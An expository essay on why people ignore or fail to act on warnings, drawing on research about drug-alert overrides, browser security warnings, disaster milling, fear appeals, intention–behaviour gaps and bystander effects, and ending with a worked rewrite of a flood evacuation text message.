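Prescribing software interrupts doctors with alerts about allergies, drug interactions and doses, often many times a day. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, meaning they went ahead with the prescription despite the alert.

These rates do not show how many alerts doctors failed to read or how many overrides were mistakes. A doctor may rightly override an allergy alert because the patient has since taken the drug without trouble. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014), Karen Nanji and colleagues found that clinicians overrode about 53% of alerts, and reviewers judged about 53% of the overrides they examined to be appropriate. This implies that clinicians wrongly overrode about a quarter of all alerts.

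The average combines very different rates for different types of alert. The reviewers judged 92% of allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of overrides of alerts about patients with poor kidney function. So most of the overridden allergy alerts had interrupted doctors unnecessarily, while most of the overridden kidney alerts should have been acted on. Even when an override was appropriate, the doctor may not have read the alert. A doctor who dismissed every allergy alert unread would often be right, and might start dismissing kidney alerts the same way.

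### Whether to give up on mandatory disclosure

Citing failures like these, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that laws requiring businesses, doctors and others to disclose information seldom achieve their purpose, and that lawmakers should stop relying on them.

They argue that lawmakers turn to disclosure because it is cheap for the government and offends few people. When borrowers get into trouble with loans, for example, lawmakers can require lenders to disclose more. Each requirement seems worthwhile on its own, because the information could help someone, but nobody adds up the total. A single form can contain too much to absorb, and even if every form were short, people would still meet too many of them in a day. Each new disclosure takes attention from the existing ones. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also doubted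 that simpler forms would help much, because a simple account of a complicated choice leaves out things people need to know.

The usual reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider is that better design can make some disclosures work, and the browser warnings support this. They are short, they appear only when something seems wrong, and the user can respond at once by leaving the page. Licence agreements have none of these advantages. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's case is therefore much stronger against long documents sent to everyone than against brief warnings shown to few people.

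Their point about accumulation still applies to well-designed warnings. A full-screen warning works partly because most web pages do not have one, and it would lose this advantage if every regulator required its own. The same is true of notices on chatbots. Disclosure can also have benefits even when few people read it. Customers can look up their rights in a contract when something goes wrong, and having to publish a fact sometimes changes how the discloser behaves.

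### Choosing a design

Issuing fewer warnings is the most direct response to habituation. Vance and colleagues cite an online experiment in which showing people a message more often cut the share who immediately noticed a change in it to a third. Deciding which warnings to remove is difficult. A hospital that deleted the alerts doctors overrode most could lose some that doctors were wrong to override, so it should first review a sample of overrides for each type of alert. Someone needs to be responsible for the total number of warnings, because each department will consider its own essential.

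The same problem arises inside a single document. In *How Effective is Mandatory Disclosure?*, Mitts examined a proposal to warn consumers only of terms that are both unfavourable and unexpected. He identified these by asking one group of participants which unfavourable terms they would not expect in a contract. A company could use the same method to decide what belongs in its 250 words. It should ask its customers rather than its lawyers, who already know what the contract contains. The method may miss a term that most people expect but that surprises the few it harms.

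A warning should appear where the recipient is making the choice. Akhawe and Felt describe an experiment in which researchers sent fake emails to 60 people who thought they were in a study about shopping. Of those who followed the links, 90% fell for the attack when Internet Explorer showed a passive warning, which did not block the page. The figure was 45% with Internet Explorer's blocking warning and zero with Firefox's.

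The important facts also have to be in the warning itself. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of SSL warnings. Chrome stated the type of error in the main text, and users responded differently to different errors. Firefox showed the error type only in a second window, after most users had decided to continue, and it made little difference to their response.

A warning shown at the final step of a choice comes too late if the person has already decided. A customer who has compared five phones, picked one and typed in her card number is unlikely to start again because of a notice beside the "Pay" button. The seller would do better to put the notice on the page where she compares the phones. Similarly, if a drug alert appears after a doctor has explained the prescription to the patient, the doctor has to reopen that conversation to act on it.

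Good experimental evidence supports changing a warning's appearance, but this only slows habituation. In the app experiment, compliance fell by 11 points in three weeks even when the warnings changed. Changing the appearance can also make a genuine warning harder to recognise. If a bank's security messages never look the same twice, customers may find it harder to spot a fraudulent one. The bank could vary the colour or layout but keep its name and the signal word fixed. If a warning is useless, varying its appearance only wastes more of people's attention.

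The evidence is weaker for forced pauses, such as the extra click or countdown that designers often add in the hope that people will think again. About 85% of Firefox users who opened the last of the three steps for dismissing an SSL warning completed it. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision when they see a warning, and that further clicks rarely change it.

Giving people more time with a warning may help. Of the Chrome users who dismissed an SSL warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who left the page did so within 3.5 seconds. However, more careful people may simply take longer, so this does not show that making the first group wait would have changed their minds. People can ignore a warning until a countdown ends, and in an emergency the delay may do harm. A pause probably works better if the recipient has to do something that requires reading,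 such as entering the patient's kidney test result before confirming a dose.

Sometimes the sender can remove the danger instead of warning about it. When an otherwise ordinary web page tried to load something from a site on the malware list, Chrome replaced the whole page with a warning. Firefox blocked the dangerous item and displayed the rest, which protected users without requiring them to notice, read or decide anything. A safe default like this suits cases where the sender is nearly always right about the danger and almost everyone would want the same protection.

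A safe default does harm when the sender is wrong, because the recipient may never learn that something was blocked or how to get it back. A browser that silently blocked every site with a faulty certificate would cut people off from many harmless sites. People who find a block too strict may also switch to a product without it.

Defaults can also preserve a risky choice. When Firefox users decided to trust a site despite an SSL warning, a box that made the decision permanent was already ticked. Only 21% of those who reached the box unticked it. Most people will leave a default unchanged, so designers should check what happens to those who do.

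## Getting a warning believed and applied to oneself

People seldom act on a warning as soon as they read it. They first ring a relative, turn on the news or look outside to see whether the neighbours are packing. Disaster researchers call this search for confirmation *milling*. According to the National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), a review of research on public alerts, people do this regardless of the hazard, the technology used to send the warning or its source.

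Milling can be sensible because a second warning can justify acting when the first did not. In the earlier example, harm was about 15% likely after one warning. The same warning from an independent, equally reliable source would raise that to about 77%. But a neighbour who only repeats the broadcast adds no evidence about the danger, and consulting them may use up time the recipient needs to get away.

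### What shortens the search

People decide sooner when several sources they trust tell them the same thing. Because people disagree about who is credible, Mileti and Peek recommend a joint announcement, for example by the mayor, scientists from the local university and the head of the local Red Cross, over the commonly advised single spokesperson. Lindell and Perry consider fairness, lack of bias, accuracy and willingness to tell the whole story central to trust. Officials sometimes hold back bad news for fear of causing panic, but Mileti and Peek report that panic is very rare, and that people who suspect they are not hearing the whole truth may stop believing the source.

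Hearing a warning from several sources helps only if the sources agree. Facts change during an emergency, so an update can look like a contradiction. Mileti and Peek advise repeating the last message, then stating what has changed and why. A flood agency might write: "At noon we told Mill Lane to stay at home. The river has since risen half a metre, so please leave by four."

People also judge a warning by what they can see. Mileti and Peek note that people are less likely to believe a flood warning on a sunny day, or when their neighbours are staying put. Some dangers, such as radiation, are invisible. The sender can partly make up for this by describing the evidence, such as the reading on a gauge upstream.

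The National Academies report that people are more likely to act on a warning when they see or hear of others doing so. But part of this apparent influence may come from shared danger, since neighbours who evacuate together may all have seen the same floodwater.

Longer messages may help too. *Milling and Public Warnings* (Wood, Mileti and colleagues, 2017) found that longer warnings made people less inclined to search for more information than shorter ones did, although the study measured intentions rather than behaviour in an emergency. Few people read long disclosures, but someone already looking for information will read more than a shopper who wants to finish paying. But the National Academies cite research in which people under stress read only a few words of messages like those sent to mobile phones, and seldom opened links. The sender should therefore put the place, the action and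 the deadline first, followed by the supporting evidence.

### Distrust in the field

Severe floods struck Somalia in late 2023. BBC Media Action, a charity that studies how people use information, interviewed people in Baidoa and Mogadishu about the warnings. PreventionWeb's *Why don't people always act on early warnings?* reports that nearly all had received warnings by radio, television or social media and found them clear and timely, but most did not follow the advice. Some distrusted the information or its source, and some believed forecasting the weather interfered with God's will. One participant had thought the forecasters were committing a sin and had not known that forecasting was a science.

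Others feared for their safety if they left their settlements, or could not afford to do what the warnings recommended. These people may have fully believed the warnings. A more accurate forecast would not have helped them or the people who objected to forecasting itself. A religious leader who saw no conflict between faith and forecasting might have persuaded the objectors, but PreventionWeb argues that senders have to build such trust before a crisis.

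People may also trust someone they know more than an official source. Mileti and Peek cite a study of the Three Mile Island accident in which people who knew an employee of Metropolitan Edison, the company that ran the plant, were less likely to evacuate. They may have been reassured by the employee, or may already have thought well of the company.

### Accepting the danger for other people

Some people accept that a danger is real but do not expect it to affect them. More proof that the danger is real will not change their minds, because they already believe that.

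In *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (1980), the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. On average, they rated their own chances higher for good events and lower for bad ones. Weinstein then asked other students to list what affected their own chances of experiencing eight of these events. Students who read the lists became less optimistic about the same events, though some optimism remained. This suggests that people think of their own advantages and forget that others have advantages too.

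Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn objected in 2011 that accurate answers could produce the same averages. Suppose ten students in a class of 100 have a 41% chance of a disease and the other 90 have a 1% chance. The average chance is 5%, so the 90 are right to call their risk below average. If they each answer −1 on a scale from −3 to +3, and the ten at high risk answer +3, the class average is −0.6. The class looks optimistic although nobody has made a mistake. A survey that happens to miss the few people at high risk will exaggerate this effect.

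If this explanation is right, people should look pessimistic about rare good events, since most of them have a below-average chance. John Chambers, Paul Windschitl and Jerry Suls found this pattern in 2003, and it is hard to explain if people simply expect the best for themselves. Some people may still be too optimistic, but to show this a researcher has to compare each person's estimate with that person's own risk, using a source such as a flood map or a medical record.

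A sender can distinguish optimism from disbelief by asking two questions, such as "How likely is the river to flood the town?" and "How likely is it to flood your house?" Someone who disbelieves the warning will give a low answer to both. An optimist will give a high answer to the first and a low answer to the second. Someone whose house stands on a hill will correctly give the same answers as the optimist, so the sender should also ask for the reason.

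### Judging unwelcome evidence more harshly

A warning can also make people more critical of the evidence because they dislike what it implies for them, which psychologists call defensive processing. Ziva Kunda demonstrated this in *Motivated Inference* (1987), using an article that claimed caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men, whom the article did not threaten, showed no difference.

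The seriousness of the threat seems to have affected how the women judged the evidence, because the gap between the two groups appeared only when the article described the health risk as serious. Heavy consumers who felt well had some evidence of their own that caffeine was harmless, but this should have made them doubt the article however serious it said the risk was.

*Appeal to fear in health care* summarises 1953 research in which Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach identified three defensive reactions to messages that cause anxiety. People avoided thinking about the subject, became aggressive towards the communicator, or tried to ward off the message by forgetting it or minimising the threat.

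A defensive reader may sound exactly like a careful sceptic, since both point out weaknesses in the evidence, but a sceptic applies the same standard to reassuring evidence. If a factory manager says that a study of 200 workers that found a solvent harmful is too small, but accepts a study of 50 that found it safe, sample size is probably not his real objection. A sender could also test for defensiveness by asking him to judge the same evidence about a solvent his factory does not use.

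### Choosing not to find out

*Information Avoidance* (2017), by the economists Russell Golman, David Hagmann and George Loewenstein, reviews research on people who choose not to get information they know is available and free. Unlike the shoppers in the previous section, who skipped a contract because reading it would take too long, someone avoiding information may leave a bank statement unopened because they suspect it contains bad news.

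In a large study of investors, *Financial Attention* (2016), Nachum Sicherman, George Loewenstein and colleagues recorded how often people logged in to their retirement accounts each day, and found that log-ins fell by 9.5% after the stock market declined. Researchers call this the ostrich effect. Many of these investors would have known from the news that the market had fallen, but they had to log in to see what the fall had done to their own savings.

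Some people may log in after a rise because they enjoy seeing their gains or want to sell, so the figure does not show that every investor who stayed away was avoiding bad news. Avoidance can also be sensible. A saver 30 years from retirement who would not change her investments loses nothing by not checking them, and may avoid selling in a panic.

People who avoid information cannot disbelieve it, because they do not yet know what it is. A sender can tell avoidance from disbelief by offering the information free and immediately, and asking anyone who refuses what they expect it to show. Someone who thinks a home radon test is worthless will usually not mind seeing the result, but someone who refuses because the result might be bad takes the test seriously. Some people decline to learn their genetic risks for the same reason.

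### Knowing without feeling

Jan Karski, a courier for the Polish underground, secretly entered the Warsaw ghetto in late 1942. He also went to Izbica, a transit ghetto. There, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, he saw thousands of Jews forced into freight cars that were taking them to their deaths. In 1943, he described what he had seen to Felix Frankfurter, a Jewish justice of the US Supreme Court. Karski later told Stanford News that Frankfurter asked some technical questions and then replied, "I am unable to believe what you have told me." When a Polish diplomat asked whether he thought Karski had lied, Frankfurter said that he did not, and that this was different from being unable to believe him.

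Karski had met plainer disbelief in Britain. Lord Selborne, a government minister, compared his report to the false First World War stories of German soldiers killing Belgian babies, which officials had tolerated because the stories were good for morale. Frankfurter seems to have treated the report differently. In his 1943 *An Account of Karski's Conversation with President Roosevelt*, Karski named Frankfurter among the people who told the President about Karski's materials and encouraged him to look at them. Frankfurter is unlikely to have done so if he thought Karski was a liar.

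The evidence for what Frankfurter meant is thin. The best-known accounts of his reply are Karski's own recollections, which vary in wording. In the *Jan Karski audio interview*, Karski recalled Frankfurter mentioning conflicting reports, so ordinary doubt may have played a part. Karski himself blamed a limit of the mind, saying in an account reproduced in Facing History & Ourselves' *The Difference between Knowing and Believing* that the facts were "beyond the human imagination".

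An experiment by Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor, published in 2000, shows a milder form of this gap. They asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient from a mental hospital. When told that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing an act of violence, 21% of the clinicians refused to discharge him. When told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would do so, 41% refused. The two statements give the same probability, so the clinicians could not reasonably have believed one and doubted the other. The researchers found that the second wording brought to mind frightening images of violent patients.

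A recipient with this problem will say that the warning is true and may repeat it to others. The sender should therefore ask what the recipient expects to happen and what they have changed because of it. A town councillor may agree that a dam is unsafe and urge the mayor to read the engineer's report, but leave her elderly mother living below the dam. More proof that the dam is unsafe would add little, but an accurate map of how deep the water would be in her mother's street might help her imagine the flood.

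### Frightening messages

Senders often respond to indifference by making the warning more frightening. A *fear appeal* is a message that tries to frighten people with the harm they will suffer if they ignore its advice, such as a picture of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours this method, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers it ineffective.

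The communication researcher Kim Witte set out the most influential theory, the extended parallel process model, in 1992. Recipients first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they ignore it. If it seems serious, their response depends on *efficacy*, the belief that a protective act works and that they can carry it out. People with high efficacy try to control the danger, while those with low efficacy try to control their fear by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or turning against the sender. For example, a smoker who thinks that quitting would help and that she can manage it may ring a helpline after seeing a warning picture of a diseased lung, while one who has failed to quit five times may cover the picture.

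*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) tested this and other theories by combining 248 samples totalling 27,372 participants. Fear appeals improved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, so a typical person who received the more frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. Messages worked better if they included an efficacy statement, which assures recipients that the recommended action works or that they can do it. Messages without one did not backfire on average, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

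Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok had reached a more cautious conclusion in 2013. They included only experiments that measured behaviour and varied threat and efficacy separately, so that every combination of high and low could be compared. Only six studies qualified. Greater threat changed behaviour by 0.31 standard deviations when efficacy was high, but had no significant effect when efficacy was low. On this view, a campaign that frightens people who feel helpless does not change their behaviour, and averaging across all fear appeals hides this.

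An anti-smoking experiment by Norman Wong and Joseph Cappella, which Tannenbaum and colleagues included in their analysis, shows the pattern. Among 277 people whose messages lacked an efficacy statement, greater threat barely changed their intentions (−0.01 standard deviations). Among 278 whose messages included one, greater threat raised intentions by 0.81 standard deviations.

The two reviews conflict less than they seem to. Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded whether a message contained an efficacy statement, not whether its audience felt able to act. Someone who already knows how to get a vaccination can act on a warning without such a statement. The finding that warnings without one do not backfire is therefore weak evidence about people who feel helpless. Peters and colleagues addressed that question more directly, but with only six studies they could not rule out a small benefit or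 a small harm.

In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) used 158 comparisons to examine separately the effects of telling people that the recommended action works and that they are able to take it. Fear appeals that said the action worked had an average effect of 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 for those that did not address this. Telling recipients that they were able to act made no significant difference, but only one of the experiments that varied efficacy within a fear appeal varied this reassurance on its own, so its value is uncertain. Telling people that something is easy may also do little to make them feel capable of it.

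Messages in the analysis that told people the recommended action was difficult had an average effect of only 0.09, and the data were consistent with anything from a slight harm to a modest benefit. Individual messages can also have unwanted effects. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes a study in which Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed people images of sick children to encourage vaccination, and the images increased belief in the false claim that vaccines cause autism.

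There is much less evidence about what people go on to do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured behaviour, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus did not change how many people got vaccinated.

Before using fear, a sender should ask a few recipients whether they think the recommended action would work and whether they could take it. If they doubt that it works, evidence that it does is likely to help more than a more frightening description of the danger. If residents of a flood plain have no way to leave, the agency warning them should arrange buses before trying to frighten them with the risk of drowning.

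## Telling people what to do and making it possible

A resident who is sure the river will flood her house tonight may still stay, either because the warning left out where to go or because she has no car. Both cases look to outsiders like a household ignoring a warning, but rewriting the message can help only in the first case.

### The tetanus experiment

*Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior* (Leventhal, Singer and Jones, 1965) describes how psychologists at Yale University tried to get students vaccinated against tetanus. They varied how frightening the message was and how precisely it told students what to do. According to Anecdote, a storytelling blog, the university health centre was already giving the vaccine free, and the students read one of two booklets containing the same information about the free vaccine. The low-fear booklet described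 the disease dispassionately, while the high-fear booklet used dramatic descriptions and colour photographs of patients.

Some readers of each booklet also received a specific plan, with a campus map showing the health centre, the hours when the vaccine was available, and a request to look through their week for a convenient time to go. The others read only a general recommendation to get vaccinated.

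The frightening booklet improved students' attitudes to vaccination and strengthened their intentions to get it, but it did not lead more of them to the health centre, whereas the plan did. Later accounts usually put the vaccination rate at about 28% with the plan and 3% without it. If the researchers had relied on the questionnaire alone, they would have concluded that fear was what mattered. Leventhal and colleagues found that some fear was necessary for students to act, even with the plan, but that raising it further made no difference.

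Final-year students probably knew where the health centre was, so they would have learned little from the map. Choosing a time may have mattered more, but the experiment tested the map, the hours and the timetable together, so it cannot show which of them worked.

The sample was also small, with about 30 students in each group, so 28% and 3% mean roughly eight students and one. Chance alone would produce such a lopsided result only about once in 80 attempts. The plan therefore probably helped, but it's unclear how much, because the rate would have halved if four of those eight students had been busy that week.

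### Online warnings with and without instructions

A much larger experiment also compared threats with instructions. Van Bavel and Rodríguez-Priego (2016), in *Nudging Online Security Behaviour with Warning Messages*, asked 5,065 people in five European countries to buy desktop wallpaper from a mock online shop. Part of their payment depended on how safely they behaved. Everyone in the four groups below saw a "Navigate safely" pop-up, which then stayed at the top of the screen.

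One group saw nothing more. A second also read that carelessness could compromise their personal data or put a virus on their computer. A third instead read that they could easily reduce the risk by choosing secure connections, logging out and using passwords that mixed upper and lower case, numbers and symbols. The last group read both messages. Each group had just over 500 people.

| | Reminder only | Threat | Instructions | Both |
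|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the secure connection | 83% | 87% | 87% | 86% |
| Chose the trusted vendor | 52% | 67% | 63% | 68% |
| Average password strength (out of 6) | 3.03 | 3.08 | 3.44 | 3.51 |
| Logged out | 18% | 18% | 36% | 32% |

The threat had no effect on logging out, while the instructions doubled the rate. Participants who wanted to log out had to think of it themselves, because the shop only asked them to leave and fill in a questionnaire, and the log-out button was in a corner of the screen. A threat may be enough when the safe option is easy to see. It did raise the share of participants who chose a vendor safely, on a page that showed a free download with no security signs beside a €2 download with a trust mark.

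The threat may also have been more effective than the table suggests. After seeing it, 66% of participants dropped out, compared with 62% of those who saw only the reminder, and van Bavel and Rodríguez-Priego suspect that the most worried people left. The instructions assured participants that staying safe was easy, so they may have worked partly by raising efficacy. They also increased the use of the trusted vendor, even though they did not mention it, so some of their effect was probably a general increase in caution. However, 64% of the people who read an instruction to log out did not do so.

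*Using protection motivation theory in the design of nudges* (Van Bavel, Rodríguez-Priego and colleagues, 2019) reports that instructions improved security more than a threat did. This is probably not independent confirmation, because the sample of 2,024 equals the total of the four groups above and came from the same five countries.

People sometimes ignore an instruction because following it would stop them doing what they came to do. A student who needs a program for tomorrow's assignment may ignore the warning "Do not download this file" because obeying it would leave her without the program. *Warning! A Comprehensive Model* (2015), a conference paper on digital security, proposed that warnings should include alternatives, and described field and laboratory experiments to test its model of how warnings work. The student's warning could include a link to the official version of the program.

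The trusted vendor in the European experiment was an alternative of this kind because it let people buy the wallpaper with less risk. The choice of vendor varied more between groups than the other three behaviours did. But every group could choose either vendor, so the experiment did not measure how many people would have taken the risk without the safer one.

### The gap between intending and doing

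Researchers call the difference between what people intend to do and what they do the *intention–behaviour gap*. Intentions predict behaviour fairly well. McDermott (2016) cites an average correlation of 0.53, so differences in intention account for about 28% of the variation in behaviour. But this figure doesn't show what happens when a warning changes someone's intention. A woman who has run every Sunday for years intends to run next Sunday and probably will, largely out of habit. If a doctor persuades her brother to form the same intention, he has no habit to help him.

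*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experimental tests of treatments that had strengthened people's intentions. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations but changed behaviour by only 0.36. For an act that half of people would do anyway, an effect of 0.36 is roughly equivalent to raising that share to 64%.

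The gap may be wider for acts that people have to repeat. McDermott contrasts Webb and Sheeran's result with Ryan Rhodes and Lionel Dickau's 2012 meta-analysis of experiments on physical activity, which found an average change in behaviour of only about 0.15. *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, a review article, reports that statistical simulations also show that changing intentions does not guarantee a change in behaviour.

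To study the gap between intentions and behaviour, Sheina Orbell and Paschal Sheeran sorted people by whether they intended to act and whether they did (Prestwich, 2015). In a 2002 review, Sheeran found that in a typical study about 47% of people who intended to act didn't, while about 7% of those who didn't intend to act did so anyway. Most of the gap therefore comes from people who agree with the advice but don't carry it out, and giving them more arguments for acting is unlikely to help much.

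### If–then plans

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed that people could close some of this gap by deciding in advance when and where they would act. He called such a plan an *implementation intention*. Someone whose goal is "I will get vaccinated this month" could make one by choosing the day, time and place.

1. Choose a single act that would achieve the goal, such as walking to the clinic.
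2. Choose a moment that is certain to come and easy to recognise, such as the end of Tuesday's lecture.
3. Join the two in one sentence: "If Tuesday's lecture has ended, then I will walk straight to the clinic."
4. Think of the likeliest obstacle and plan for that too: "If the queue is too long, then I will book a place for Thursday before I leave."

According to Gollwitzer, the plan makes the chosen moment easier to notice and lets the person act without deciding again. A student who has only decided to go at some point has to remember during the week and choose each time whether to go now or later.

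In a 2006 meta-analysis of 94 tests, Gollwitzer and Sheeran found that such plans improved goal achievement by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. A typical person who made a plan did better than about 74% of those who did not.

Large trials in everyday settings have found smaller effects. Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2011) worked with a company that offered its employees free flu vaccinations at work. All 3,272 employees in the trial received a letter giving the times and places of the clinics. Some letters also had a space to write down either the date or the date and time they planned to go. About 33% of employees without a prompt got vaccinated. The rate was 4.2 percentage points higher with the date-and-time prompt and 1.5 points higher with the date prompt, though the smaller difference could have been chance. If the prompts had worked as well as the average plan in the meta-analysis,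 the rate would have risen to about 58%.

Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2018) found no benefit when they asked gym members to choose the days and times of their visits over the next two weeks. The trial of 877 people was precise enough to rule out a large effect.

The settings explain some of this difference. Participants in the smaller studies often wanted to reach the goal and made their plans under a researcher's guidance. Many employees who received Milkman's letter may not have wanted a vaccination, and others may have left the space blank. Her comparison group also had the clinic times, so the trial measured only what the prompt added to clear instructions. Small studies may also have been more likely to be published if they found large effects, which would inflate the average.

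A few extra percentage points are still worth having when a prompt takes only a line of print. Prompts suit a single act at a known time and place, such as attending a clinic, but they cannot help someone who has decided against the act or has no way to do it.

### When people cannot afford to act

The trial in which a frightening flipchart about tetanus failed to increase vaccination also tested the effect of cash. In *Psychic vs. Economic Barriers to Vaccine Take-Up*, Sato and Takasaki (2019) studied why women in rural Nigeria were not getting vaccinated against tetanus. According to the trial's ISRCTN registration of the same title, they expected psychological factors to be major barriers, and expected both cash and an emphasis on the severity of the disease to increase vaccination.

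Sato and Takasaki offered some women cash for coming to a clinic and others cash only if they were vaccinated against tetanus there. If women disliked or feared the vaccine, fewer should have come when they had to accept it to get the money. The researchers found no evidence of such reluctance, and 95.7% of the women who only had to turn up chose to be vaccinated anyway. A message designed to frighten women about tetanus did make them think it more severe, but their decisions depended strongly on monetary costs.

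The design could have missed mild reluctance, because cash might have been enough to overcome it in either group. Women may also feel differently about a newer vaccine. But a clinic closer to home or the bus fare would probably have helped these women more than a scarier leaflet.

Transport can decide who survives a disaster. More than a quarter of households in New Orleans had no car when Hurricane Katrina approached in 2005. In a survey of 680 evacuees in Houston shelters, Mollyann Brodie and colleagues asked those who had not left before the storm why they had stayed. Roughly a third said their main reason was that they had no car or other way to leave. People with savings or relatives nearby were less likely to end up in a shelter, so this share is probably too high for the city as a whole. Still, a more clearly worded warning would not have given the people without transport a way out,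 and others who had a car may have had no money for a motel.

Even advice that sounds free can cost money to follow. PreventionWeb reports that the flood warnings in Somalia advised people to boil water as well as to evacuate. Boiling water takes fuel every day, and a family living in a makeshift shelter may have to choose between fuel and food.

Suppose closing for the day would cost a market trader £60 but save £400 of stock if there were a flood. By the cost–loss rule, closing is worthwhile only if the chance of a flood is above 15%. If the council paid her £40 to close, the threshold would fall to 5%. At a 10% chance, she would therefore be right to follow the warning only if the council paid her. But the rule doesn't help if she can't afford to lose the £60, because she may then be unable to close even when a flood is almost certain.

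Officials can find out whether residents are staying because they have no way to leave by asking something like "If a free bus stopped here at five, would you get on it?" A resident who says yes needs the bus, but one who says no may doubt the warning or be caring for someone who cannot travel, so the official should ask why before rewriting the message. The answers show only what people intend to do, and the number who board a real bus is better evidence.

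### Feeling informed instead of acting

The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton suggested in 1948 that information could itself get in the way of action, an effect they called the *narcotizing dysfunction* of the mass media. People who follow the news closely spend time reading about problems and discussing them, which leaves less time to act on them. Their consciences are clear because they are concerned and well informed, and they come to treat knowing about a problem as a way of dealing with it.

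Unlike people who have habituated to a warning, these people are still paying attention. A man might read every article about an unsafe dam above his town and be able to explain what is wrong with the spillway, yet never ask the council when it will repair the dam or find out where his family should go if it fails.

Lazarsfeld and Merton offered this as an argument about society rather than an experimental finding, and direct evidence for it is weak. Surveys generally find that people who follow the news participate more in politics. This counts against a simple version of the claim, but they may have been more interested in politics to begin with, and might have participated even more if they had read less news.

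Research on token gestures offers some indirect support. Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza (2014) found that people who made a small gesture of support for a cause in public were less likely to give it substantial help later than people who did so privately. But a gesture such as accepting a free badge differs from learning about a danger, so a better test would give randomly chosen people more information about a problem, ask whether they felt they had done their part, and record what they then did.

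Until someone has done this, a sender should not hold back useful information for fear of making people passive. The sender would do better to ask people to act while they are still thinking about the danger. A council holding a public meeting about the dam could have residents register for evacuation alerts before they go home, instead of giving them another leaflet.

### Rewriting a warning

Suppose that a river is likely to flood a caravan park tonight, and the local authority has drafted this text message:

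> Elevated river levels may pose a risk to life in low-lying areas. Residents should remain vigilant and take appropriate action.

The message is true but not actionable. A better version would be:

> Ferry Lane caravan park will probably flood tonight. Water could be a metre deep by 9 pm. Leave by 6 pm and go to Northfield School, Station Road, which is open all night. Free buses leave the park gate at 4, 5 and 6 pm. If you cannot reach the gate, ring 01632 960142 by 5 pm and a driver will come to your door. If water has already surrounded your caravan, do not walk or drive through it. Ring 999.

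Each change repairs a particular step between the warning and the act.

| Change | Step it repairs |
|---|---|
| "Ferry Lane caravan park" replaces "low-lying areas" | Applied to oneself |
| "A metre deep by 9 pm" replaces "elevated river levels" | Understood |
| "Leave" replaces "take appropriate action" | Action known: the act |
| "By 6 pm" | Action known: the deadline |
| "Northfield School, Station Road" | Action known: the place |
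| Free buses and a driver who comes to the door | Carried out |
| What to do if water has surrounded the caravan | Action known: the fallback for people who read the message too late |

The authority cannot make all these changes by rewording the message. Someone has to open the school, hire the buses and find a driver before it goes out. If 25 of the 80 households on the park have no car and nobody to give them a lift, even a perfectly worded message could get only 55 households out. With the buses, all 80 could leave.

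The deadline falls three hours before the water is likely to be deep, which gives residents time to confirm the warning before they go. A deadline of 8:30 pm would leave no spare time if a bus broke down. Some people would wait for the fallback if it sounded easier than leaving, so the message offers it only to people the water has already cut off.

The rewrite does little to persuade a resident who doubts the forecast. The authority could add a reading from an upstream gauge, but each extra sentence makes it more likely that someone will overlook the bus times. It could instead send a warden round the park to answer doubts in person and ask each household which bus it intends to catch, which would prompt people to make a plan.

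Before sending the message, the authority should show it to two or three residents and ask where they would go, when they would leave and how they would get there. One of them may say that she would take the five o'clock bus if she could bring her dog. The authority then needs to find out whether the school accepts dogs and put the answer in the message.

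## Making one person responsible for acting

Someone at the local authority still has to ask the school about the resident's dog. An official who hears the question alone will probably ring the school, but if five officials hear it in the same meeting, each may assume that another will ring, and nobody does. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each person feels less obliged to act when others could act too. It can stop people from acting even when they have noticed a warning, believe it and know what to do.

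A group may also do nothing because of *pluralistic ignorance*, in which each person takes the others' calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. For example, an office worker who smells burning sees her colleagues typing and assumes somebody has burnt some toast, while they see her working and assume the same. People may also keep quiet for fear of looking foolish if there is no fire. A manager can reduce diffusion of responsibility by making one person responsible for acting, but this will help less if that person thinks nothing is wrong.

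### The seizure and the smoke

Darley and Latané staged a seizure during a discussion of college life, which students held over an intercom from separate rooms. Only one microphone worked at a time, so nobody could tell what the other listeners were doing. One participant, actually a recording, mentioned being prone to seizures, and in his second turn he began to choke and ask for help. Depending on how many voices had joined the discussion, each student believed that nobody else could hear the victim, or that one or four others could.

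| Other people thought to be listening | Reported before the voice stopped | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds |

Every student who thought no one else was listening to the victim eventually went for help, compared with 62% of those who thought four others were listening. Nobody who had waited three minutes went after that. Many of those who stayed had trembling hands and asked afterwards whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still torn over whether to help when the experiment ended. The groups had only 13 to 26 students each, so the percentages are rough, but chance alone would rarely produce differences this large.

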